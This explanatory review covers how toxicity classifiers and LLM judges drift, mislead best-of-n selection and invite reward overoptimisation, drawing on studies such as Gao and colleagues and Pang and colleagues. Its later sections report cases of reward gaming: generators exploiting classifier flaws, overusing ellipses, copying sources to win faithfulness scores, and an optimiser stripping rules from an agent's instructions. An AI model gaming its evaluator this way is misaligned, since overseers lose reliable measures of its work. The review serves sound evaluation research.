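A classifier that someone else controls can become less accurate even if the publisher keeps the same generator and genre. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, gave users no way to select an earlier version, and told them that it could not announce every update. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a newer version of Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the original dataset to 11,676.

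Some of this was probably an improvement, because many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", which are often harmless. But even when a classifier improves, its new scores can't be fairly compared with its old ones. Researchers who score their own method with the current version and copy rival methods' scores from older papers usually give themselves an advantage, because the newer scores tend to be lower. The detoxification method UDDIA had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it. When Perspective rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6%.

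The updates also affected HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds models over time and had kept each model's original toxicity scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places. Many models had such similar scores that a small change in the classifier was enough to reorder them.

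LLM judges have the same weakness, and vendors replace them often. At MagicSchool, upgrading a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and Rohlfs and colleagues spent considerable time confirming that the product had not got worse. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average grade shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

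An average can hide more serious changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three judges. The newer Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral judge gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, so someone reading only its explanations might not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same version could still distinguish good from bad, so a test on code reviews alone would have missed the failure on proposals.

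The usual precaution is to fix the judge's version where the vendor allows it and to keep an anchor set, a collection of texts that the team rescores whenever the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to the judge. They advise recalibrating if only the scale has moved, rescoring the team's texts if their order has changed, and rejecting a version that no longer separates them. The anchor texts need to resemble the texts the judge will score. For example, the newer Gemma judge looked clearly stricter on the researchers' constructed examples, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on ordinary proposals.

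### What Perspective's closure does to past results

Fixing a classifier's version doesn't help if the service shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model on the same scale as the models in RealToxicityPrompts or HELM. Researchers will also be unable to rescore old and new outputs together, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended. Published figures will remain, but often without a record of which version of Perspective produced them.

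Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive is a snapshot, so it doesn't show what scores earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Hartmann and colleagues advise using it only for historical comparison, and using human labels or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights for new evaluations. Downloadable weights would prevent silent updates, but a classifier could still have errors learned from its training data. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation, it may score swearing as toxic regardless of the author's intent.

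A team could score the archived texts with a replacement classifier and work out how its scores relate to Perspective's. The conversion would be reliable only for text like that in the archive, and from January 2027 nobody will be able to check it on a new model's output.

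## Whether agreement with people is enough to pick texts by score

Even if the publisher's classifier keeps the same error rates on new stories and its scores correlate well with readers' ratings, it could be nearly useless for choosing among four stories written for the same prompt. Some prompts lead to hopeful stories almost every time, so a classifier whose scores depend only on the prompt will agree with readers across a dataset, even though it gives all four stories the same score.

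### Agreement between prompts and within them

The publisher generates four stories for each of three prompts and asks readers to rate their hopefulness from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the classifier's score, then the readers' average rating (all illustrative):

| Prompt | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funeral | 0.24 / 25 | 0.28 / 45 | 0.32 / 15 | 0.36 / 35 |
| A failed exam | 0.44 / 45 | 0.48 / 60 | 0.52 / 45 | 0.56 / 50 |
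| A reunion | 0.64 / 75 | 0.68 / 55 | 0.72 / 85 | 0.76 / 65 |

Across the 12 stories, scores and ratings correlate at 0.83, but within each prompt the correlation is zero. If the publisher keeps the highest-scoring story for each prompt, it gets stories rated 35, 50 and 65, which average 50, the same as all 12 stories. The readers' favourites for the three prompts average 63.3.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each score as its prompt's average plus the story's deviation from that average, and do the same for the ratings. With equally many stories per prompt, the covariance across all stories is then a sum of two parts:

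Cov(scores, ratings) = Cov(prompt averages) + Cov(deviations)

The second part is zero in this table, so all the agreement comes from the prompt averages. Best-of-n depends only on the deviations, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same average.

Agreement between prompts is still useful for other purposes. If the publisher wanted the four most hopeful stories out of the 12, the classifier would pick the four about a reunion, which average 70. It could also correctly show that this month's prompts led to more hopeful stories than last month's.

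### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models. Three came from the same model, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg used a stored reference label as a proxy for each answer's true quality.

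The main outcome was recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge actually delivers:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than random picking and 100% for one that always finds the best answer. In the publisher's table, recovery is 0%.

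GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale, and in about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. When the top answers tie, the choice among them is random.

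The within-prompt correlation, r, is a good guide to recovery for a simple reason. If the deviations are normally distributed, an answer whose score is z standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected quality r·z standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores is on average some number κ of standard deviations up (1.03 for n = 4). Picking by score therefore gains r·κ and perfect picking gains κ, so recovery equals r for any n. Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and their results come close to this rule:

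| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Each judge's recovery is within six points of its within-prompt correlation, while its overall correlation overstates recovery by 11 to 23 points. Some judges are good enough to select texts, at least from four candidates.

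These results depend on the reference labels, which Landesberg took as given from an earlier evaluation pipeline. GPT-5.2's figures may be high because it judges well or because it resembles whatever produced the labels. Random noise in the labels would also lower the within-prompt correlation more than the overall one. If noise made up a tenth of the labels' variance, correcting for it would raise the within-prompt figure for GPT-5 from 0.27 to about 0.34 and the overall figure from 0.47 to 0.50. Noise of that size would explain only part of the gap between the two figures.

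Measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of test texts. Each prompt also had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A publisher that tests its classifier on a mixture of very hopeful and very bleak stories would get a similarly inflated result.

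A pilot with 24 prompts is closest to the publisher's situation, because one generator wrote all four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated with the reference scores from GPT-5.2 at 0.70 overall, but at only 0.29 within prompts. Recovery was 2.2%, though this figure is very uncertain with so few prompts.

Recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't solve the problem. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges in this way, their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

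The publisher can measure recovery directly by having readers rate all the candidates for a sample of prompts. With labels for only a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg would have estimated GPT-5's recovery at 23% (95% confidence interval: 17% to 29%).

### Whether comparing texts in pairs helps

If a judge gives two stories the same score, the publisher can ask it directly which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery for best-of-2 selection rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The recovery figures are too high for similar answers, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful one. The 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although their labels differed are better evidence. Direct comparison agreed with the labels on 78.5% of them, so the judge could often distinguish answers to which it had given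 the same score.

People may also be more consistent when they compare texts. *EvolvR* (2025), which trains a story evaluator on pairs, reports that human ratings of stories were significantly more consistent when people compared two stories than when they scored each one separately.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to four candidates. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs for each of 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% with ordinary scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with ordinary scores. For both models, the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main study that the two settings can't be directly comparable. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons instead raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of those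 prompts had all six comparisons.

Comparing texts in pairs introduces its own error, because the order of the two texts can affect the verdict. In *StorySpark*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare 5,600 pairs of story premises in both orders, and the two verdicts conflicted for 42% of pairs. The tournament deliberately matched premises with similar ratings, so many of these comparisons were close.

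### When the search keeps selecting

Landesberg studied only a single round of selection, whereas evolutionary search selects in every generation. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* ran each search for 30 generations, with ten new candidates in each, and tracked the best fitness so far, which can never fall. When fitness is based on the length of a delivery route, a rise in the best fitness is a real improvement. When fitness is a noisy score, some of the rise is luck, because selection favours texts whose scores happen to be too high. This upward bias in the winner's score is called the optimiser's curse.

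The publisher needs to distinguish two sources of the bias. Random error changes each time the judge scores the same story. Systematic error stays with the story, such as a bonus for sunshine. Suppose, for illustration, that true hopefulness averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Both errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 10, and all three quantities are independent and normally distributed. To isolate the effect of selection, suppose too that later generations write no better than the first. The search keeps the highest-scoring story so far:

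| Stories scored so far | Winner's recorded score | Winner's average score when rescored | Winner's true hopefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 93.4 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| 1,000 | 106.1 | 87.4 | 68.7 |

Because the three quantities vary equally, hopefulness, systematic error and random error each contribute a third of the winner's lead. When the winner is picked from 1,000 stories, its recorded score is 56.1 points above average, with 18.7 points from each. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise removes only the random error. Averaging a hundred new scores would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be 18.7 points too high. Rescoring with a trained classifier removes neither error, because its scores don't vary between runs.

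Repeated selection also passes systematic error on to later stories. Breeders of plants and animals calculate the next generation's improvement by multiplying the parents' advantage by the share of it that offspring inherit. If the top fifth of the publisher's stories become parents, their average score is 24.2 points above that of the whole pool. If new stories inherit everything in their parents' text, the average score rises by 16.2 points. Half of that rise is hopefulness and half is systematic error. The random error isn't passed on because it was never in the text.

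Random error seems to be a fairly small part of LLM judges' scores. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), GPT-6-Luna rated the technical quality of people's writing three times, with a reliability of 0.85, so about 15% of the variance in single ratings came from differences between runs. The judge in *Evolution without an Oracle* scored charts with a reliability of 0.90, at a setting that increased its randomness. The remaining variance mixes quality with systematic error, and rerunning the judge cannot separate the two.

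*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* describes an error that rescoring is unlikely to remove. Human raters found human-written and AI-written stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but an LLM judge strongly favoured the AI-written ones. If the publisher started from human-written stories, a search using such a judge could replace them with generated ones that were no better.

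Luck can also come from the choice of test items. If the publisher evolves its generator's instructions and scores each version on stories about 16 topics, one version may win because it happens to suit those topics. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as solving maths problems and sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of items.

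With 16 items in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a related set of runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instructions they would replace, so there were few real improvements to find. These tasks have correct answers, so testing on fresh items was enough to reveal the true result. If a hopefulness classifier is biased, its scores on fresh topics would still be biased, even though luck in the selection would no longer inflate them.

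Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, although individual estimates were still off by about six points. Stricter rules for accepting a change during the search did not beat the simple rule over whole runs.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate procedure. After the search, the procedure freezes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores ten percentage points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's plain average and may understate the performance of the one version a publisher would use.

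### What readers made of evolved texts

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* directly tests whether people like what an LLM judge has selected. Six annotators, all co-authors or their colleagues, rated 140 texts from 28 runs on a five-point scale. Two people read each text without knowing which method produced it. These ratings showed the loss of agreement at scores between 0.995 and 1.

The researchers chose the ranges to contain similar numbers of texts, so this range was not just a few outliers. A weak correlation among top scorers is a warning sign of gaming but not proof of it, because it can occur even when selection is still improving quality.

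One search method kept the 100 highest-scoring texts as examples for writing new ones, and readers gave its texts an average of 3.53. The full method, which also sought variety, got 3.90. Sampling without search, from a fixed prompt with hand-written examples, got 4.13. Each average covers only 15 texts, so chance could explain these differences. The researchers also picked these texts from across the range of sentiments, genres and endings, so the comparison doesn't test each method's highest-scoring texts.

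The starting texts made a larger difference. Readers' ratings averaged 3.90 when the full method began with hand-written examples and 2.23 when it began with texts that the model wrote without examples. The judge's scores did not clearly differ between the two versions, and the researchers suspected gaming in the second.

Gaming was more obvious when an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning, replaced the LLM judge. The fitness score was a text's similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts were very similar to the phrase. Readers' average ratings for four versions of this search ranged from 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 for the same versions with an LLM judge.

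More recently, Yang and colleagues used an LLM judge to evolve story premises one element at a time, from the setting to the final twist. The judge scored each partial premise for fascination, completeness and originality, and its comments guided the next revision. Four students then rated 20 of the finished premises and 20 from MoPS, an earlier method that combines story elements without evolving them.

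| Property | Evolved, judge (0–100) | MoPS, judge (0–100) | Evolved, readers (1–5) | MoPS, readers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fascination | 87.78 | 87.09 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| Completeness | 87.45 | 87.83 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Originality | 83.37 | 77.78 | 3.12 | 2.66 |

The readers' ratings support the largest gain in the judge's scores, which was in originality, but not the small gain in fascination. Readers rated titles from a Reddit writing forum 2.81 for fascination, slightly above the evolved premises, although the judge had scored those titles 5.5 points lower. With 20 premises per method, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be chance. The readers saw only a sample of each method's output, so their ratings don't show whether the premises with the highest scores were better than the rest.

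Other work on evolved text relies on automatic scores for its main results. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, evolution raised the average score on a set of reasoning and writing tasks from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the judge that guided the search also gave the final scores. On software tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9% over three rounds, while the share of tasks completed in full fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, or from two tasks to one out of 55. This drop is too small to show harm, but the rise in requirements met did not bring more finished tasks.

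*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a quality-diversity score of 63.3 for creative writing, against 44.8 for *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. This score is the sum of the highest fitness found in each cell of a grid of text types. Selecting the highest scores makes the sum subject to the optimiser's curse, and a search can raise it by finding texts whose fitness is overestimated by a larger amount.

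## What happens to real quality as optimisation continues

Selecting by an imperfect score always wastes some effort. Finding out whether and when harder optimisation also makes the publisher's stories worse requires measuring true quality repeatedly during the same search. With human raters, that would take very many ratings.

### A model in place of the readers

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by defining true quality as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers written by a generator. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

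The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the gold score, the researchers set the unoptimised generator's average to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each set of experiments. A low α means that quality rises slowly, and a positive β means that it eventually falls. If β were zero, optimising against a poor classifier would waste effort but never lower quality.

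The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation.

### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

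d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·e^(α/β − 1)

Quality returns to its starting level when d reaches twice its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e (about 2.7) times that value for reinforcement learning. KL divergence is then 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

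Suppose the publisher's stories average 50 points for hopefulness, with α = 10 and β = 2.5. The best-of-n peak is then at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147. The illustrative results are:

| Stories per prompt | d | Average hopefulness of the story kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 57.4 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 60.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 59.5 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56.6 |
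| 24 million | 4.00 | 50.0 |

Choosing among 60,000 stories gives a worse result than choosing among six, but a better one than taking the first story the generator writes. The advantage over taking the first story lasts until the publisher is choosing among about 24 million.

Stopping too early loses little quality. At half the peak's d, best-of-n gives three quarters of the maximum gain, which in this example takes about six stories, compared with 147 at the peak. A publisher that doesn't know where the peak is should therefore choose a small n.

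### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The size of the generator mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher score. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

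The smooth curves average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidate answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge.

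Most people would probably prefer the sponge, which illustrates the study's main limitation. The gold model is itself a classifier, so the experiment can't detect damage that doesn't show up in the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimisation, which their set-up leaves out. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture. If they share some errors too, the measured decline is probably smaller than the one human readers would see.

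### Newer tests with stronger models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their mathematical model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a given text is a suitable response to the prompt, then the average gain in quality is at most

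σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts, and nobody has any information about the quality of the others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that quality then falls.

The researchers tested how the amount of training data affects proxy models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold score for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing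 returns. The researchers tested only the height of the peak, not the shape of the curve on either side of it, and they used no human raters and did not train the generator.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train generators, on a task close to the publisher's. The generators wrote two stories for each prompt, an LLM judge chose the better one, and training made stories like the chosen one more likely. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, using votes to decide which was better. It matched the votes on 79% of pairs left out of its training.

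The researchers expressed quality as Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise wins and losses. With a judge specially trained for the task, one generator's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version's story would beat the final version's in about 85% of the gold model's comparisons. With the same judge but without its special training, the generator's peak was lower but its final rating was higher, at 542, so which judge was better depends on when the generator's training stopped.

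Some runs declined less. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. In eight matched comparisons, generators trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish, and those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, yet their generators had the lower peak in seven of the eight comparisons. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than a later version with 82.3%.

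With a reasoning judge, larger generators peaked sooner. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps, and the two smallest peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared generators at equal KL divergence instead of equal numbers of steps.

High gold ratings did not guarantee varied stories. In one highly rated run, 94% of the generator's stories at its peak had the same opening line. A publisher would reject most of them, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot penalise an opening for being common. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories produced under the two types of judge, it preferred those produced under verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, no better than chance. The ranking of the two types may therefore depend on the gold model,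 which was itself a verdict-only judge.

### How a classifier with 99.3% accuracy failed

A falling curve shows that the texts got worse, but not what went wrong. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) studied this with Sudoku puzzles, because a simple program can check whether a completed grid is valid. The generator received the first part of a grid as a row of digits and had to supply the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid.

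The classifier was trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The grids labelled valid included 500 deliberately planted invalid ones, which made up 0.05% of the data and were the only grids in it that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test grids from the same collection, but it accepted all of another 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

Reinforcement learning then made this rare error common. The average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

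The test could not have revealed the problem, because the test grids had the same labelling error and reproducing it counted as correct. Even with the right test labels, the fault would have lowered measured accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. If the publisher's annotators had marked every story ending in a wedding as hopeful, its classifier could pass a test in the same way and then fill the catalogue with such stories.

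*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case outside the laboratory, involving systems that automatically rewrite the instructions of document-review agents. A software bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. When an agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

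### Harmless patterns and unfamiliar texts

A classifier can learn a shortcut even from correctly labelled data. In a second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used data in which nearly all the invalid grids repeated a digit in their last nine digits, while valid grids never did. Checking for this repetition was enough to classify the data almost perfectly, and the classifier's test accuracy was 99.9%. During early training, the generator produced about 133,000 grids without such a repetition. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, but they received an average reward of 0.983.

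The same thing happened with real translations from Chinese to English. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on translations in which experts had marked the errors, so that it could predict whether each word or punctuation mark was free of error. The experts had found no errors in 98.3% of the ellipses, so the classifier rewarded them. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the generator's translations contained an ellipsis. The generator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for ordinary training.

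In another run the generator favoured "conduct", a word that is rare in the data but almost always correct there. It wrote that a newspaper in Ankara "has been able to conduct the military information". In a third run it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such phrase would only lead the generator to overuse another, perhaps one harder to notice.

A classifier can also fail on texts unlike any in its training data. In a third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that didn't. The generator's reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. In another case, a summarisation model's reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the source articles supported its summaries. No summary in the classifier's training data was shorter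 than seven tokens. After the summarisation model was trained, more than 90% of its summaries were one or two tokens long, or empty.

These experiments used small models, and Pang and colleagues designed the Sudoku data to contain faults. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can amplify a tiny fault until it dominates the output, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Generators that learned to copy

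Larger generators can find shortcuts too. Many question-answering systems first retrieve relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer from them. Developers often score the answer for faithfulness, meaning how well the passages support it. Faithfulness is easy to measure because a judge can check it without knowing the correct answer. But an answer that copies a sentence from the passages is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't answer the question.

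Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained such generators on word-matching measures that stood in for the criteria these judges use. Many learned to copy their sources word for word, which a faithfulness judge would rate highly. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the trained generators averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Across 12 retrained generators, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

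The accuracy figure counts only answers the generator states itself, so part of the drop comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones. When a generator stated its answer first and then copied, the answer remained and the copied text only added clutter. Another habit, repeating the question inside tags, did not reduce accuracy. Nagori concludes that some kinds of gaming do more harm than others.

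Average scores can also hide the copying, because they don't show how many answers went unscored. RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic measures, returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of answers from the generators that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the untrained model.

Penalising badly formatted output, a common precaution against gaming, made the copying worse. The copy rate was 0.99 in runs with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only the study's other precaution, a cleaning step. Nagori trained the generators on stand-ins for the judge's criteria, not on the judge's own scores, so the results don't show how quickly training on the judge itself would lead to copying.

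### Limiting how far the generator moves

The most common remedy is a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found works like stopping training early. At any given divergence from the initial model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

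A KL penalty can also fail to stop a generator from exploiting a metric's flaws. Pang and colleagues trained a translation model against BLEURT, a metric that predicts experts' ratings. Very repetitive translations were so rare in BLEURT's training data that it did not learn to give them low scores. As the generator's BLEURT score rose, its translations of long passages became increasingly repetitive, even with a large KL penalty.

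In other cases the penalty replaces one problem with another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes another generator that learned to copy when rewarded for faithfulness. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the generator's refusals more than doubled and its answers became shorter and less informative. A direct penalty on copying made it refuse most questions. The paper's own remedy rewards only sentences that the generator wrote itself, that add information beyond the question and that the passages support. Two LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to those from every other training method, but rated them about equal to the untrained model's.

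A strict limit on how far training can move the generator from its original version can also reduce gains in real quality. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of this limit and found that the peak gold rating was highest under the weakest limit, at 1,122, compared with 357 under the strongest. Those generators had not yet reached the point where quality falls, so a tighter limit only reduced their gains.

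Stopping at the right moment would have prevented much of the harm in these experiments. The generator that fell from 803 to 501 would have kept its best rating if training had ended at the peak. But the training classifier's score keeps rising after the peak, so it can't show when to stop. A stopping point from an earlier run may not help, because the peaks in Raychev and colleagues' experiments came anywhere from step 130 to the end. The publisher would have to measure quality independently several times during training. For best-of-n, it could fit α and β to readers' ratings at a few values of n and use them to calculate the peak.

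### Repairing the score

Another approach is to combine several classifiers, for example by averaging their scores or using the lowest. If five classifiers each overrate a different set of stories, the lowest score will rarely be too high. But if they all learned from the same mislabelled data, they will all make the same mistake, as any classifier trained on the grids ending in 7 probably would. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The title of the second study says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

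New labels deal with the cause more directly. The developer periodically asks people to judge the generator's latest texts and retrains the classifier on their answers, so it can learn that the weddings or ellipses are not improvements. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new classifier for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

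R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This adds βd·log k to the gain from a single stage. If, for illustration, α = 10 and β = 5 for the publisher's generator, a single stage peaks at d = 2.72 with a gain of 13.6 points, and four stages covering the same distance would gain 32.4.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The calculation also can't hold for many stages. With seven, it predicts a gain of 40.0 points, but if hopefulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived for this distance is 38.4, however good the classifier. Even under the formula's assumptions, new labels reduce only the damage that β describes and don't recover the effort wasted because of a low α.

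The classifier needs new labels as well as new texts. Raychev and colleagues' judges assessed fresh stories from the current generator throughout training, but the judges never changed, and quality still fell in some runs. Pang and colleagues consider repeated human labelling an effective remedy if the developer can afford enough of it. The labels must also be accurate, because people who consistently misjudge the new texts would train new errors into the classifier.

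The easiest way to repair an LLM judge is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated 54 collections of code. Under the original instructions, the judge's rating matched the reference rating exactly for 46.3% of them. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, set maximum scores for code with certain defects and told the judge to check its reasoning, but agreement never rose above the original figure. In the sixth round, Wahi left the criteria alone but made the judge write its reasons before giving a score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

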